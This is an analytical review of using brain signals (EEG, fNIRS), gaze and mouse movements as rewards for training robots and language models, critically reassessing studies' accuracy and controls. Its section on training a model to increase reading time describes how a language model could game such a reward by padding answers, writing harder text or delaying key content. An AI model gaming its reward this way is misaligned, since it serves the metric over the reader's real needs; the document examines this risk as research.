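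Most experiments cannot separate surprise from disapproval because the robot's errors are both wrong and uncommon. In most of the 13 robot studies in the review, the researchers staged errors in 20 to 35 percent of trials. Ehrlich and Cheng used an error rate of 50 percent in half of their blocks, but they split the errors between two wrong directions, so the right direction was still the most likely one. These experiments leave open how people respond to correct actions at unexpected moments, or to actions whose correctness is a matter of opinion. An experiment could separate surprise from disapproval by including welcome surprises and predictable failures.

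The distinction matters for training because a robot gets nearly everything wrong when it starts learning. If the ErrP mainly reflects surprise, it should weaken as the observer comes to expect failure, and the robot would receive too few penalties when it most needs them.

The labels rarely help because they usually record whether the program staged an error, not what the person thought of it. *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026) improves on this by using participants' reports of whether they perceived an error while watching an agent move through a maze.

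### From a brain response to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually favours actions that earn higher rewards. The simplest reward for a robot arm is sparse, with points for finishing the task and perhaps penalties for collisions, but nothing for progress. An arm that moves at random may never finish, and so never learn what counts as success. Engineers can design a dense reward that also scores progress, but this takes expertise and they have to redo it for each task. Adding extra rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping, and the ErrP is one possible source of them.

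In the training loop, the robot acts, the person watches, and a decoder uses the next second or so of EEG to estimate *p*, the probability that the person's brain produced an error response. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, add this number to the task reward as follows:

*r*_total = *r*_task + α × (0.5 − *p*)

The weight α sets how much the EEG affects the reward. With α = 0.3, an action with *p* = 0.8 loses 0.09 points and one with *p* = 0.2 gains 0.09. When the decoder is undecided, at *p* = 0.5, the EEG adds nothing. If α is too large, the robot may get more reward for moving in ways that evoke no error response than for finishing the task.

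### How many penalties are false

Ehrlich and Cheng's experiment gives realistic accuracy figures for decoding brain responses to a robot's errors. Eleven people pressed an arrow key to show where a target had appeared, and a small humanoid robot then turned its head towards the target or away from it. Using a separate decoder for each person, the researchers identified 66.1 percent of the wrong turns and 70.6 percent of the correct ones.

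Suppose a robot performs 1,000 actions, of which 20 percent are wrong, and is penalized whenever such a decoder detects an error. It will receive about 132 penalties for its 200 wrong actions and 235 for its 800 right ones, so 64 percent of the penalties will be false. That share falls to 31 percent if half of the robot's actions are wrong and rises to 89 percent if only 5 percent are. The Bayes factor of a penalty is 66.1 ÷ 29.4, or about 2.2, almost the same as for Broca's area and language.

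These false penalties can make a system that acts on each one less accurate. For example, a robot might sort 1,000 objects into two bins, get 80 percent right, and switch bins whenever the decoder detects an error. It would correct 132 of its 200 mistakes but move 235 correctly sorted objects to the wrong bin, so its accuracy would fall to about 70 percent.

Decoding errors matter less when the robot is learning, because it can average over many attempts. The decoder still penalizes 66 percent of wrong actions and only 29 percent of right ones. If its mistakes are independent, about 13 responses to each of two actions, one wrong and one right, are enough to separate their average penalties by two standard errors. But averaging does not remove systematic mistakes. If the observer's brain responds to every sudden movement, the robot will learn to avoid all of them, including useful ones.

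Decoding accuracy depends heavily on what the person is watching. When a cursor on a screen replaced the robot's head, with the same people and procedure, accuracy rose from 69.0 to 90.6 percent. A decoder trained on the cursor and tested on the robot detected only 34.9 percent of the errors. Ehrlich and Cheng therefore advise recalibrating a decoder before using it on a new task.

### Experiments with live EEG

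*Correcting robot mistakes in real time using EEG signals* (Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, 2017) was an early and widely known demonstration in which a robot sorting objects corrected its choice when a decoder detected an error response in the person watching. *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Su Kyoung Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017) used error-related potentials (ErrPs) as the reward for a robot learning which action each human gesture called for. Achanccaray and colleagues report that in later work by this group, the robot learned better when the decoder detected errors better, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. In a game by Ehrlich and Cheng, people guessed from a robot's gaze which of three objects it had chosen, and the robot adapted its gaze to their ErrPs. Correct guesses rose from 33 percent to between 70 and 90 percent within 10 to 40 trials. These results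 are encouraging, but the tasks had few possible actions and a clear moment of error.

*Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training* (Vukelić, Bui and colleagues, 2023) compared live EEG with key presses. A simulated arm had to carry a block past a wall to a target, moving in one of six directions at each step. A green arrow showed the best direction before each move, so observers checked the arm against the arrow and needed no preferences of their own.

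Three people gave feedback by EEG and three others pressed "y" or "n", with 1,000 judgments per person. The researchers trained a small network on each person's judgments to predict which moves the person would approve. The network suggested moves to the arm early in the arm's training, and its influence gradually faded to nothing. The researchers did not add the judgments to the reward. They also repeated the training with 30 percent of the key presses reversed, to imitate a poor decoder. The table shows the arm's final score, which combines success with the directness of its path and has a maximum of 1.

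| Feedback | Score for each of three people |
|---|---|
| Key presses | 0.653, 0.618, 0.628 |
| Key presses, 30 percent reversed | 0.691, 0.475, 0.674 |
| EEG (decoder AUROC 0.77, 0.65, 0.53) | 0.587, 0.332, 0.603 |
| None (sparse reward only) | 0.228 |

Vukelić and colleagues conclude that EEG feedback speeds up learning and can rival explicit feedback. The average scores, 0.51 for EEG and 0.63 for key presses, partly support this. But the best EEG score came from a decoder with an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing, and reversing 30 percent of the key presses improved the result for two of the three people in the key-press group. Evidently, the quality of the feedback had little effect on the final score. One possible reason is that almost any early guidance helps an arm that would otherwise move at random. Training a network on random judgments would have tested this. The decoder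 may also have been better than it appears, because its AUROC is an imprecise estimate from only about 60 trials.

### Simulated arms and recorded EEG

Two 2025 studies from Korea University used a harder task, in which a simulated arm had to pick up an object and carry it past obstacles to a goal. They are *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, by Kim, Shin and Lee, and the paper by Kim, Shin and Jang that gives the formula above.

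Both studies replayed EEG recordings of 12 people from Ehrlich and Cheng's experiment instead of recording their own, so the people whose brain responses supposedly guided the arm had never seen it. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis on the first study, confirms that the recordings were reused.

The decoder for each person was trained on data from the other 11 people, which is the right way to test how well it works for new users. In the first study, its accuracy was typically 70 to 90 percent. However, about two-thirds of the trials in Ehrlich and Cheng's experiment contained no error, so unless the researchers balanced the data, a decoder that always output "no error" would be right about 67 percent of the time, which is only slightly below the lower end of that range.

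In the last third of the first study's training, the arm succeeded in 39 percent of attempts with EEG feedback, none with the sparse reward and 54 percent with a hand-designed dense reward. Its paths were no more efficient with EEG feedback than with the sparse reward. The second study trained the arm for longer and tested five feedback weights.

| Feedback weight α | Success rate | Average collisions |
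|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

With a weight of 0.5, the arm did worse than with no EEG feedback. Kim, Shin and Jang suggest that too much weight amplifies the decoder's noise and makes the arm overcautious. But in the first study, the highest weight tested, 0.7, gave the best results. Anyone setting up a new robot would therefore have to find the weight by trial and error, which requires a separate measure of success. The second paper also says that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but the arm had more collisions at 0.1 and 0.2 than with no feedback. Results varied greatly between runs. At a weight of 0.3, the standard deviation of the success rate was 0.45, close to the maximum possible, so the arm must have succeeded nearly always in some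 evaluations and nearly never in others.

The biggest problem is how the recordings were matched to the arm's movements. The second paper says that the recordings were "streamed sequentially" through the decoder, and the first describes them as "time-aligned", but neither gives a rule for which recording followed which movement. If the recordings were simply played in order, the feedback was unrelated to what the arm did. If the program replayed an error recording whenever the arm did something wrong, it must already have had a criterion for wrong movements, and the EEG only added noise to the result. Either way, the arm could not have learned the observers' preferences about, say, how far to stay from obstacles, contrary to what Kim, Shin and Lee suggest.

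Training the arm with random values of *p*, or with the same values in shuffled order, would help show whether the benefit comes from the EEG. Neither study reports such a test. Both report that feedback from people with weak decoders also helped, which they interpret as robustness, but one would expect the same result if the benefit did not come from the EEG.

### NEURO-LOOP and the delay of blood flow

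In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026), Santaniello, Russell and colleagues propose NEURO-LOOP, a system that uses fNIRS instead of EEG. They wanted a signal that tolerates movement better and can grade performance more finely than "error" or "no error". They studied only the decoder and did not train a robot.

The study recorded blood flow behind the forehead in 25 people as they watched or controlled an agent in three tasks: a robot arm moving a cube, a spacecraft landing on the moon, and the game Flappy Bird. When participants only watched, the agent performed well at first, then began to fail at a random point and kept failing until the attempt ended. The labels came from the agent's performance, so they do not show whether the observer noticed or minded.

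The decoders had to classify performance as either good or poor, or as good, poor or very bad. Guessing would give an F1 score of 0.50 with two classes and 0.33 with three. For people in the training data, the average scores were 0.67 with two classes and 0.46 with three. For new people, scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.54 with two classes and from 0.26 to 0.33 with three, which is essentially no better than guessing.

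The researchers then retrained the decoders with about a fifth of the new person's data. They report that this raised F1 by 17 percent for two classes and 41 percent for three, but these gains are relative to scores at or below chance. Averaged over the six conditions in their results table, F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.55 with two classes (about 13 percent) and from 0.29 to 0.41 with three. Even the improved two-class decoder would be of little use for judging a single action.

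The scores for familiar people may be too high as well. Each decoder used stretches of 5 to 7 seconds that started only 1 or 2 seconds apart, so neighbouring stretches shared most of their data. If the researchers assigned these stretches to training and test sets at random, the scores have the same problem as those for Akash and colleagues' trust sensor.

Blood flow also responds slowly, with a delay that Santaniello and colleagues put at 5 to 7 seconds. A robot that makes five decisions a second would make 25 to 35 more before the signal responded to the first. A program can shift the signal back by a typical delay, but each response lasts for seconds, so the signal blends the reactions to many decisions. In this experiment, failure usually lasted long enough for blood flow to respond. fNIRS is therefore better suited to rating a whole attempt than a single movement.

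A follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026), trains a robot on a limited set of previously recorded fNIRS signals. This avoids the need for an immediate response, but the person cannot react to what the robot does after training.

### Compared with a button press

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists on-screen ratings among the most common ways to collect human feedback for robots, and notes that brain signals need more complicated processing.

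Ehrlich and Cheng's experiment allows a rough comparison between button presses and EEG. Participants took about 0.4 seconds to press the key for the target's location and pressed the wrong one about 3 percent of the time. The EEG decoder needed 0.6 seconds of data after the robot moved and was wrong 31 percent of the time. Judging a robot is harder than locating a square, so real ratings would be slower and less accurate, but button presses could lose much of their advantage and still do better than EEG. The experiment ran at about 20 trials a minute, so the 13 responses needed to judge an action by EEG would take about 40 seconds, and one button press in that time would provide about as much information.

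Calibration adds to the effort of using EEG. Vukelić and colleagues needed 400 movements with known errors from each person before the decoder could give feedback, and the person could have rated 400 movements with a button instead. The calibration also requires someone to know which movements are wrong, and the feedback was supposed to provide that information.

The main argument for using brain signals is that rating by hand is tiring and interrupts other work. People in the NEURO-LOOP study reported a lighter workload when watching the agent than when controlling it, but controlling an agent is much more demanding than pressing a button to rate it. They also described some of the watching as "boring". According to Achanccaray and colleagues, boredom and high mental workload both weaken the ErrP. The signal is therefore likely to fade both when people have nothing to do but watch and when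 they are too busy to press a button.

A noisy automatic signal could still be useful when the person already wears the sensors, the robot repeats the same few actions many times, and a false penalty does little harm. The robot could also use the signal to decide when to ask for a rating, instead of treating it as one. Alternatively, the brain responses could be recorded once and used to train a model that predicts them, as *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) does. Its model predicts the EEG response from images of a driving scene and uses the prediction as part of the reward, so nobody has to wear electrodes while the car's software is learning. However, this would also preserve any systematic error in the original recordings. EEG has less of a convenience advantage for rating text and images, because a reader can usually click a rating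 instead.

The case for ErrPs is strongest for people who cannot press a button. Alimardani and Hiraki describe a system in which users gave commands by imagining movements, and a second decoder cancelled a command if it detected an ErrP afterwards. The error rate fell from 30 to 7 percent. A false alarm only required the user to repeat a command, and the user was already wearing the electrodes.

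## Gaze as a preference signal for language models

Chatbot users can rate an answer with one click, but *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up, and evidence that asking for ratings too often can make users less satisfied. Search engines and recommender systems learn from clicks instead, but people who read a chatbot's answer often have no reason to click on anything. Nearly all of them look at the answer, though. If their gaze showed what they liked, every answer could produce a preference label without any effort from the user.

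A long look can mean interest, difficulty or disbelief. Two people might each spend four seconds on the claim that a medicine is safe during pregnancy, one because it answers their question and the other because they suspect it is wrong. A system that treated long looks as approval would label both readers as satisfied. Gaze is only weakly related to comprehension, so it would do little to distinguish a reader who is learning from one who is lost. Researchers therefore have to find out whether people look longer at answers they prefer or at answers they reject, and studies so far have found both.

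### Predicted gaze in a reward model

GazeReward, the best-known system of this kind, scores answers using predictions of how long people would look at each word, rather than recordings of people reading those answers. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Seeing Eye to AI*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The predictions come from two models that other researchers designed and that learned from recordings of people reading ordinary English texts. One predicts total reading time. The other predicts five measures, including the length of the first fixation and the number of fixations.

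A small network converts the predictions into vectors the same size as the reward model's text vectors. GazeReward either places these vectors between two special markers before the text or adds them to the text vectors. Training is otherwise the same as for an ordinary reward model.

The researchers tested this on two public collections of rated chatbot answers, OASST1 (6,567 training pairs and 416 test pairs) and HelpSteer2 (5,938 training pairs and 364 test pairs). They built reward models on three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured how often each reward model scored the preferred answer higher. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing scores 50.

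| Language model | OASST1, text only | OASST1, best gaze version | HelpSteer2, text only | HelpSteer2, best gaze version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9 | 70.2 | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5 | 71.5 | 53.3 | 62.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3 | 71.0 | 54.1 | 58.7 |

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues describe the gains as "over 10%", which is a relative figure. The largest improvement, from 53.3 to 62.4 percent, is 9.1 percentage points, or 17 percent in relative terms. On OASST1, no version reached a relative gain of 10 percent. They also report gains of more than 40 percent for Mistral on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, but its text-only version had scored 41.2 percent there, which is worse than guessing.

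The evidence for an improvement is still fairly convincing. All 30 combinations of language model, data set, gaze predictor and method of insertion beat the text-only version, which the researchers also tuned. But the test sets are small, so an improvement of 4.3 points on OASST1 amounts to about 18 more pairs ranked correctly. The reported ranges reflect differences between three training runs and leave out the uncertainty from the choice of test pairs.

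It is much less clear that the gains have anything to do with gaze. The predictions are calculated from the same text that the reward model already receives. If *g* is the predicted gaze, then

P(preferred | text, *g*) = P(preferred | text)

because anyone who knows the text can work out *g*. Predicted gaze therefore contains no information about an individual reader, such as whether this person was bored or doubtful. It can only help the reward model make better use of the text.

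Predicted gaze may help because the predictors have learned from real recordings which words slow people down, which a reward model with only about 6,000 training pairs may not discover by itself. If so, the benefit comes from human reading in general. The extra vectors may also help for reasons unrelated to reading. They lengthen the input and add about half a million trainable parameters, and even random noise in a model's inputs can improve training by making the model less likely to memorise examples.

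The results give some support to these less interesting explanations. Both predictors helped, even though they were trained differently, output different measures and divide a word's reading time among its parts in different ways. If the content of the predictions mattered a great deal, we would expect a larger difference in how much each one helped.

A noise control would help show whether the improvement came from gaze information, but the only baseline in the GazeReward study was the same reward model without gaze features. The researchers could have replaced the gaze predictions with random numbers or with predictions for a different answer. They could also have used word length and frequency, which are the main causes of differences in reading time and need no eye tracker. If all three had helped as much as predicted gaze, the improvement would not be specific to gaze.

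### Faster training with predicted gaze

Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, went a step further and used predicted gaze to train language models. They tried two methods. One was a reward model like GazeReward's. The other used an ordinary reward model but divided its score among the words of the answer. Usually a language model receives one reward for a whole answer, with no indication of which words earned it. If the reward is *R* and the predicted reading time of word *i* is *t*ᵢ, the second method gives that word

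*r*ᵢ = *R* × e^(*t*ᵢ) ÷ (sum of e^(*t*ⱼ) over all words *j*)

In practice the units are tokens, which may be parts of words. Nouns and verbs have the longest predicted reading times, so they receive the largest shares.

Both methods reached their final level in fewer steps than training without gaze. A 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama needed 41 steps without gaze, 28 with the gaze-based reward model and 22 with the divided reward. Mistral needed 53, 29 and 31 steps respectively. Final quality was about the same in every case, as measured by a separate reward model not used in training. This was a sensible precaution, because a language model can learn to exploit the faults of the reward model that trains it.

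However, dividing the reward may speed up training no matter how it is divided. Their paper cites earlier work that divided it according to the reward model's internal attention weights, without gaze data, and also found faster training. Galliamov and colleagues did not report a version that divided the reward equally or at random, so how much gaze contributed is unknown here too.

### Real readers in a laboratory

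In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tested whether people look differently at good and bad answers. They recorded the eye movements of 24 people reading answers from OASST1. All 24 had at least a master's degree from an institution that taught in English. Each person read 30 prompts with two answers each, one answer at a time, rated both answers and then chose between them. Three people were assigned to each set of prompts. The eye tracker took 60 readings a second, which is adequate for measuring total reading time but coarse for measuring the length of a single fixation.

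People spent more time per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones. They also fixated more often, and their first fixations on words were longer. The differences were small, at 0.17 to 0.20 standard deviations. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a program that always picked the answer with less reading time per word would identify the preferred answer about 58 percent of the time, and about 60 percent of the time for the 107 pairs on which all three readers agreed.

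In these figures, "preferred" and "rejected" refer to other people's ratings in the original data set, not to the choices of the people whose eyes the researchers recorded. The researchers kept the original labels because developers would use them in training. The result therefore shows how people tend to read answers that others disliked, which is not quite the same as a sign of the reader's own preference.

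The number of words in each answer could explain why people read the rejected answers more slowly. Preferred answers had more words, and people may skim long answers and read short ones closely. Comparing only pairs of similar length would test this. Word length cannot explain the slower reading, because the preferred answers also had slightly longer words, and people look longer at longer words.

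The researchers also ran GazeReward's five-measure predictor on the same answers. It predicted longer first fixations and slightly longer reading times for the rejected answers, but no difference in the number of fixations. For the pairs on which readers agreed, where real gaze differed most, none of the predicted differences was statistically significant. The predictor therefore misses much of the difference between how people read preferred and rejected answers, yet it improved the reward model in every combination tested. This is a further reason to doubt that GazeReward works by detecting signs of preference.

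### Webcams and mouse movements

Laboratory eye trackers are impractical for a company that wants to learn from millions of users, so Chang and colleagues collected their data set, IFLLM, from workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk, who used their own webcams and mice. The workers chose topics they wanted to learn about, such as people or events with a Wikipedia page, and asked at least three questions on each. In 695 of the 1,336 tasks, two chatbots answered side by side and the worker said which answer was better. The website recorded the mouse position and estimated gaze position about ten times a second.

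Webcam data are poor, as the failed attempt to reproduce the classroom gaze results also showed. Of 83 workers, 39 fell below the thresholds for gaze data, and the researchers removed 24 of them after checking their work by hand. That left 59 workers in the final data set, but 27 people did most of the tasks.

The researchers summarised each recording with features such as the time spent on each answer, the last character reached and the average position during each twentieth of the session. They then trained a random forest to predict the worker's choice. The table gives its accuracy with different inputs, along with the results of a later training experiment. The text-only model is ModernBERT, a small language model.

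| Source of the preference labels | Accuracy (%) | Gain in answer quality after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (ModernBERT) | 55.5 | 0.12 |
| Text features, gaze and mouse | 64.2 | 0.19 |
| Text features and mouse | 62.7 | 0.35 |
| Text features and gaze | 60.9 | 0.11 |
| Workers' own stated choices | – | 0.11 |

Text predicts the workers' preferences poorly here because all the chatbots were good and the workers knew little about the topics. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which saw only the question and the two answers, agreed with the workers 53 percent of the time. A gain of almost 9 points over text is therefore notable. Unlike GazeReward's gain, it comes from recordings of the people whose preferences the model predicts.

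Part of the gain is probably an artefact of how the researchers chose the features. They trained a random forest on all the data, kept the 50 most useful features, and only then divided the data for cross-validation, so the test answers influenced which features were kept. A forest with all the features, which avoids this problem, scored 60.7 percent. The researchers also divided the data by pairs of answers instead of by worker, so the scores do not show how well the method would work for new people. They reported no random forest with text features alone, so the comparison with ModernBERT changes both the type of model and the input.

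The mouse data could reveal a choice the worker has already made, much as the joystick movements did in the driving game. Workers had to click on their preferred answer below the text, so the mouse might pass over one answer on its way to a button. Some of the features cover the whole session, including the time spent answering the rating questions. Chang and colleagues also calculated versions that leave out the estimated rating periods, but the forest could use both. Movements towards a rating button would not occur in ordinary use.

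The mouse has an advantage with long answers. Workers had to put the pointer in the text box to scroll through them, so its position followed their reading closely. With short answers the pointer could stay anywhere, and the forest relied more on gaze. However, the scores without gaze and without mouse data differ by less than two percentage points, or about a dozen of the 695 pairs, which is weak evidence that one signal is better.

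In the recordings, the workers read the answer on the left faster than the one on the right, and concentrated on different parts of each. A developer who ignored these differences could train a model on the layout of the website. This also casts doubt on a common argument for using gaze, made in the GazeReward paper by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, that eye tracking, unlike ratings, does not suffer from human biases.

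### Which way the signal points

Chang and colleagues report that people spent more time on answers they liked and read further into them. In the laboratory study, people looked longer at rejected answers. The two results may not conflict, because the laboratory study measured time per word, while IFLLM's most useful features include time on the whole answer.

A reader can spend more total time on the preferred answer but more time per word on the rejected one. Suppose the preferred answer has 70 words and the reader spends 0.50 seconds on each, while the rejected answer has 45 words and takes 0.55 seconds each. The reader then spends 35 seconds on the preferred answer and about 25 on the rejected one. A decoder that uses total time will pick the preferred answer, while one that treats slow reading as a sign of interest will pick the rejected one.

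The layout probably matters too. In the laboratory people saw one answer at a time and had to rate it, so they had reason to study a doubtful answer. With two answers side by side, a reader can abandon the worse one after a sentence. Most chatbots show a single answer, and in IFLLM the forest explained only about 5 percent of the variance in workers' ratings of single answers from 1 to 5. It did better at predicting whether workers preferred an answer to the previous one in the conversation, at 63 percent against 52 percent for text.

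### From predictions to better answers

The researchers then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Each model first learned to imitate the chatbots' answers, then was trained with a variant of DPO that gives more weight to pairs on which the decoder was confident. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers to 300 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after the DPO step. The last column of the table above gives the average change in score.

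Labels from the mouse and text produced a gain of 0.35, nearly three times that of text alone. Adding gaze lowered the gain to 0.19, although it had made the decoder slightly more accurate. Chang and colleagues suggest that the decoder overfitted noise in the imprecise webcam recordings and became confident about the wrong pairs, which DPO then weighted more heavily. They add that this seems to have harmed longer answers in particular, and the scores fit this. Adding gaze lowered the gain from 0.43 to 0.23 for long answers, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 for short ones.

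Still, overfitting would normally lower accuracy on held-out pairs, and adding gaze raised it, although the way the researchers selected features could have hidden any overfitting. The difference of 0.16 between the two gains could also be due to chance. Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, which does not include the variation from retraining the same model. The version without gaze did better for five of the eight language models and worse for three, which is a weak pattern.

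The strangest result in the table is that using the workers' own choices as labels improved the answers by only 0.11, even though these choices are what the decoder was meant to predict and so are perfectly accurate by definition. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of confidence scores, which meant they had to use a simpler form of DPO. If that is right, some of the benefit of the mouse data may come from having any graded measure of confidence, and asking workers how sure they were might have worked as well. GPT-4.1-mini may also have favored different answers than the workers did.

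An AI judge can score thousands of answers cheaply, but it can favor certain kinds of answers and may miss factual errors. To check the judge, the researchers paid workers to compare answers that Llama 3.2 3B, one of the eight models, gave to 30 questions, and told them to look up facts online. The workers rated the model's answers higher after it was trained with gaze and mouse labels, but not after it was trained with text-only labels. The judge agreed with individual workers about as well as they agreed with each other, but this agreement was fairly low, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.50. On this sample, the judge's overall scores showed the same gain for both kinds of training, so they did not reflect the difference the workers noticed.

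The check did not include the version trained without gaze, so the evidence for the highest gain in the study comes only from the AI judge. With only 30 questions and two workers per answer, a few unusual ratings could also change the outcome of the check. The paper gives two different figures for the workers' overall rating of the text-only version (−0.05 and −0.41).

### Gaze as a sign of confidence

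Gaze could also show how sure people are of a choice they have stated. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people a text prompt and two AI-generated images. The participants pressed a key for the image they preferred and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Each completed 60 trials, for a total of 1,800, and the researchers tested every decoder on people whose data had not been used to train it.

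About a second before the key press, people began to look more at the image they would choose. By the moment of the decision, they were looking at it about 80 percent of the time. Psychologists have known this pattern, called the gaze cascade, since 2003. A program that picked the last image a person looked at was right 76 percent of the time, and adding 22 other gaze features did not improve its accuracy. The last look predicted choices about as well in the sandwich experiment.

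Without the last fixation, accuracy fell to 68 percent. People had looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds on average and at the other for 2.13. Gaze therefore gives some sign of the preference earlier in the trial, but the clearest sign appears when the person is about to press the key anyway. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that training reward models on gaze alone may be premature, since asking people is nearly as fast and much more accurate.

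They see more promise in measuring confidence. People switched between the images more often when they were unsure (0.38 times a second) than when they were highly confident (0.31). The number of switches distinguished high confidence from medium or low confidence with 66 percent accuracy, compared with 55 percent for always guessing the more common class. Response time alone reached 58 percent, but the AUROC scores were closer, at 0.70 for switches and 0.66 for response time, so response time captures much of the information about confidence.

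A developer could use this to give confident choices more weight. In the reward model described earlier, each pair would contribute to the training error in proportion to a weight *w*:

error = −*w* × log[1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*_preferred − *r*_rejected))]

Alternatively, the developer could discard the uncertain pairs. In this experiment, people were highly confident in 45 percent of trials. If the decoder is right 66 percent of the time for both classes, about 61 percent of the pairs it marks as confident would really be confident, and the developer would have to discard about half the data. Participants also reported their confidence with a single key press, which is far cheaper than using an eye tracker. Some pairs of images may simply be hard for everyone, in which case a model that sees only the images might also predict uncertainty, but the researchers did not test such a model.

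Using gaze to weight choices is safer than using it as the preference label, because a mistake in the gaze signal can change how much a choice counts but cannot turn a rejected image into a preferred one.

### Training a model to increase reading time

A preference decoder only has to work on answers that already exist. Once its output is used as a reward, the language model learns to produce answers that score well, and the signal may no longer indicate preference for these new answers as it did for the earlier ones. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect. They used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, trained others to imitate it, and then optimized language models to score well on the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, but the stand-in's score rose at first and then fell.

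A model could easily exploit a reward based on reading time by writing longer answers. In the OneStop recordings, people looked at 64 percent of words for an average of 302 milliseconds each, so 50 extra words would add about ten seconds, even if they didn't improve the answer. Ordinary reward models already tend to favour length, and Chang and colleagues note that length is often their most important feature. Rewarding total reading time would strengthen this bias.

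Using reading time per word would remove the advantage of length but reward difficult text instead. Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, provide the closest evidence of what would happen. They used a model of human gaze to steer a language model towards text that people would read faster or slower, then tracked the eyes of native and non-native English speakers as they read it. Reading times and people's own ratings of difficulty changed as intended in both directions. Most of the effect came from features that influence how people process individual words.

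The experiment steered an existing model and did not train it with gaze as a reward, but it shows that a language model can increase reading time by making text harder, without making it more useful to the reader. The same method is helpful for lowering reading time, for example when simplifying official information or preparing texts for language learners, because reading time is then nearly a direct measure of the goal, which is text that is easier to read.

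Other measures would have their own side effects. In IFLLM, people were more likely to prefer an answer the further they had read into it. A model rewarded for how far people read could learn to leave the important part until the end. The reward could also count against good answers to simple questions, which often put the result in the first line, where a satisfied reader may stop.

None of this has happened in the studies so far. The models trained on IFLLM's mouse labels wrote shorter answers, with an average length of 203, down from 229. But they trained only once, on a fixed set of answers written by other chatbots, so they had no chance to learn what keeps people reading. Chang and colleagues envision a cycle in which better models attract more users, whose behaviour trains the next model. Over many rounds, even a small bias towards answers that take longer to read could accumulate.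 Chang and colleagues also warn that companies might track users without consent. This is easier with a mouse than with a camera, because a website needs no permission to record the pointer.

Ratings from the few users who give them could provide a check on such a cycle. A developer could leave these ratings out of the training data and compare them with reading time after each round. If reading time rose while the ratings fell, the developer would know to stop rewarding reading time, although users who rate answers may not be typical of those who don't.

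## EEG as a preference signal for generative models

Gaze and mouse movements show what people attend to, but people can attend equally to an answer they like and one they distrust. EEG might separate the two, since the brain has to evaluate an answer before the person can prefer it. *Collaborative Filtering with Preferences Inferred from Brain Signals* makes a similar case for recommender systems. People click on things by mistake, out of curiosity or because a headline misled them, whereas EEG only requires them to perceive the content. Several research groups have tried to use EEG to judge or train models that generate text or images.

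Two older lines of EEG research give reason for caution about this work. One appeared to turn brain activity into sentences, and the other appeared to recognise what people were looking at. In both cases, most of the success did not come from the brain's response to the text or image.

### Text generated from noise

In 2022 Zhenhailong Wang and Heng Ji described a model that turns EEG into text. They used ZuCo, a public data set of EEG and eye movements from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. The eye tracker records when the reader fixated on each word, so software can cut the EEG into one piece per word and describe each piece with 840 numbers. A network converts these numbers into vectors for BART, a pretrained language model, which uses them to predict the sentence the person was reading.

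BART writes one word at a time, and each choice depends on the words before it. In real use, those are the words it has already written, so it has to estimate

P(word *t* | EEG, the model's own words 1 to *t* − 1)

During training, developers usually supply the correct previous words instead, because one early mistake would otherwise spoil the rest of the sentence. This method is called teacher forcing. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, point out that Wang and Ji also used it when testing their model, which therefore only had to estimate

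P(word *t* | EEG, correct words 1 to *t* − 1)

A language model given the correct beginning of a sentence can often guess the next word without any EEG. A wrong guess affects only one word, because the next step starts from the correct text again. A paralysed person using such a system would have no correct text to supply.

Jo and colleagues trained and tested three language models on EEG, then did the same with random numbers. The table gives their BLEU-1 scores, roughly the percentage of output words that also occur in the correct sentence.

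| Language model | EEG, correct words supplied | Noise, correct words supplied | EEG alone | Noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 39.3 | 39.7 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Pegasus | 38.2 | 39.2 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| T5 | 43.5 | 43.6 | 16.6 | 15.5 |

Supplying the correct words multiplied the scores by 2.6 to 4.5, and the models scored about as well with noise as with EEG. Without the correct words, T5 scored one point higher with EEG than with noise, but its output was useless with either, containing more errors than the correct sentence had words.

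One test sentence described a film as neither particularly good nor monstrous. When given the correct words, the EEG model and the noise model produced the same garbled sentence. Without them, the EEG model wrote, "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." The training data include many Wikipedia biographies, so "He was" is a good guess at the opening for a model that has no information about the sentence.

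*Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026) describes a newer model, GLIM, that also generates fluent, invented sentences when its input is pure noise.

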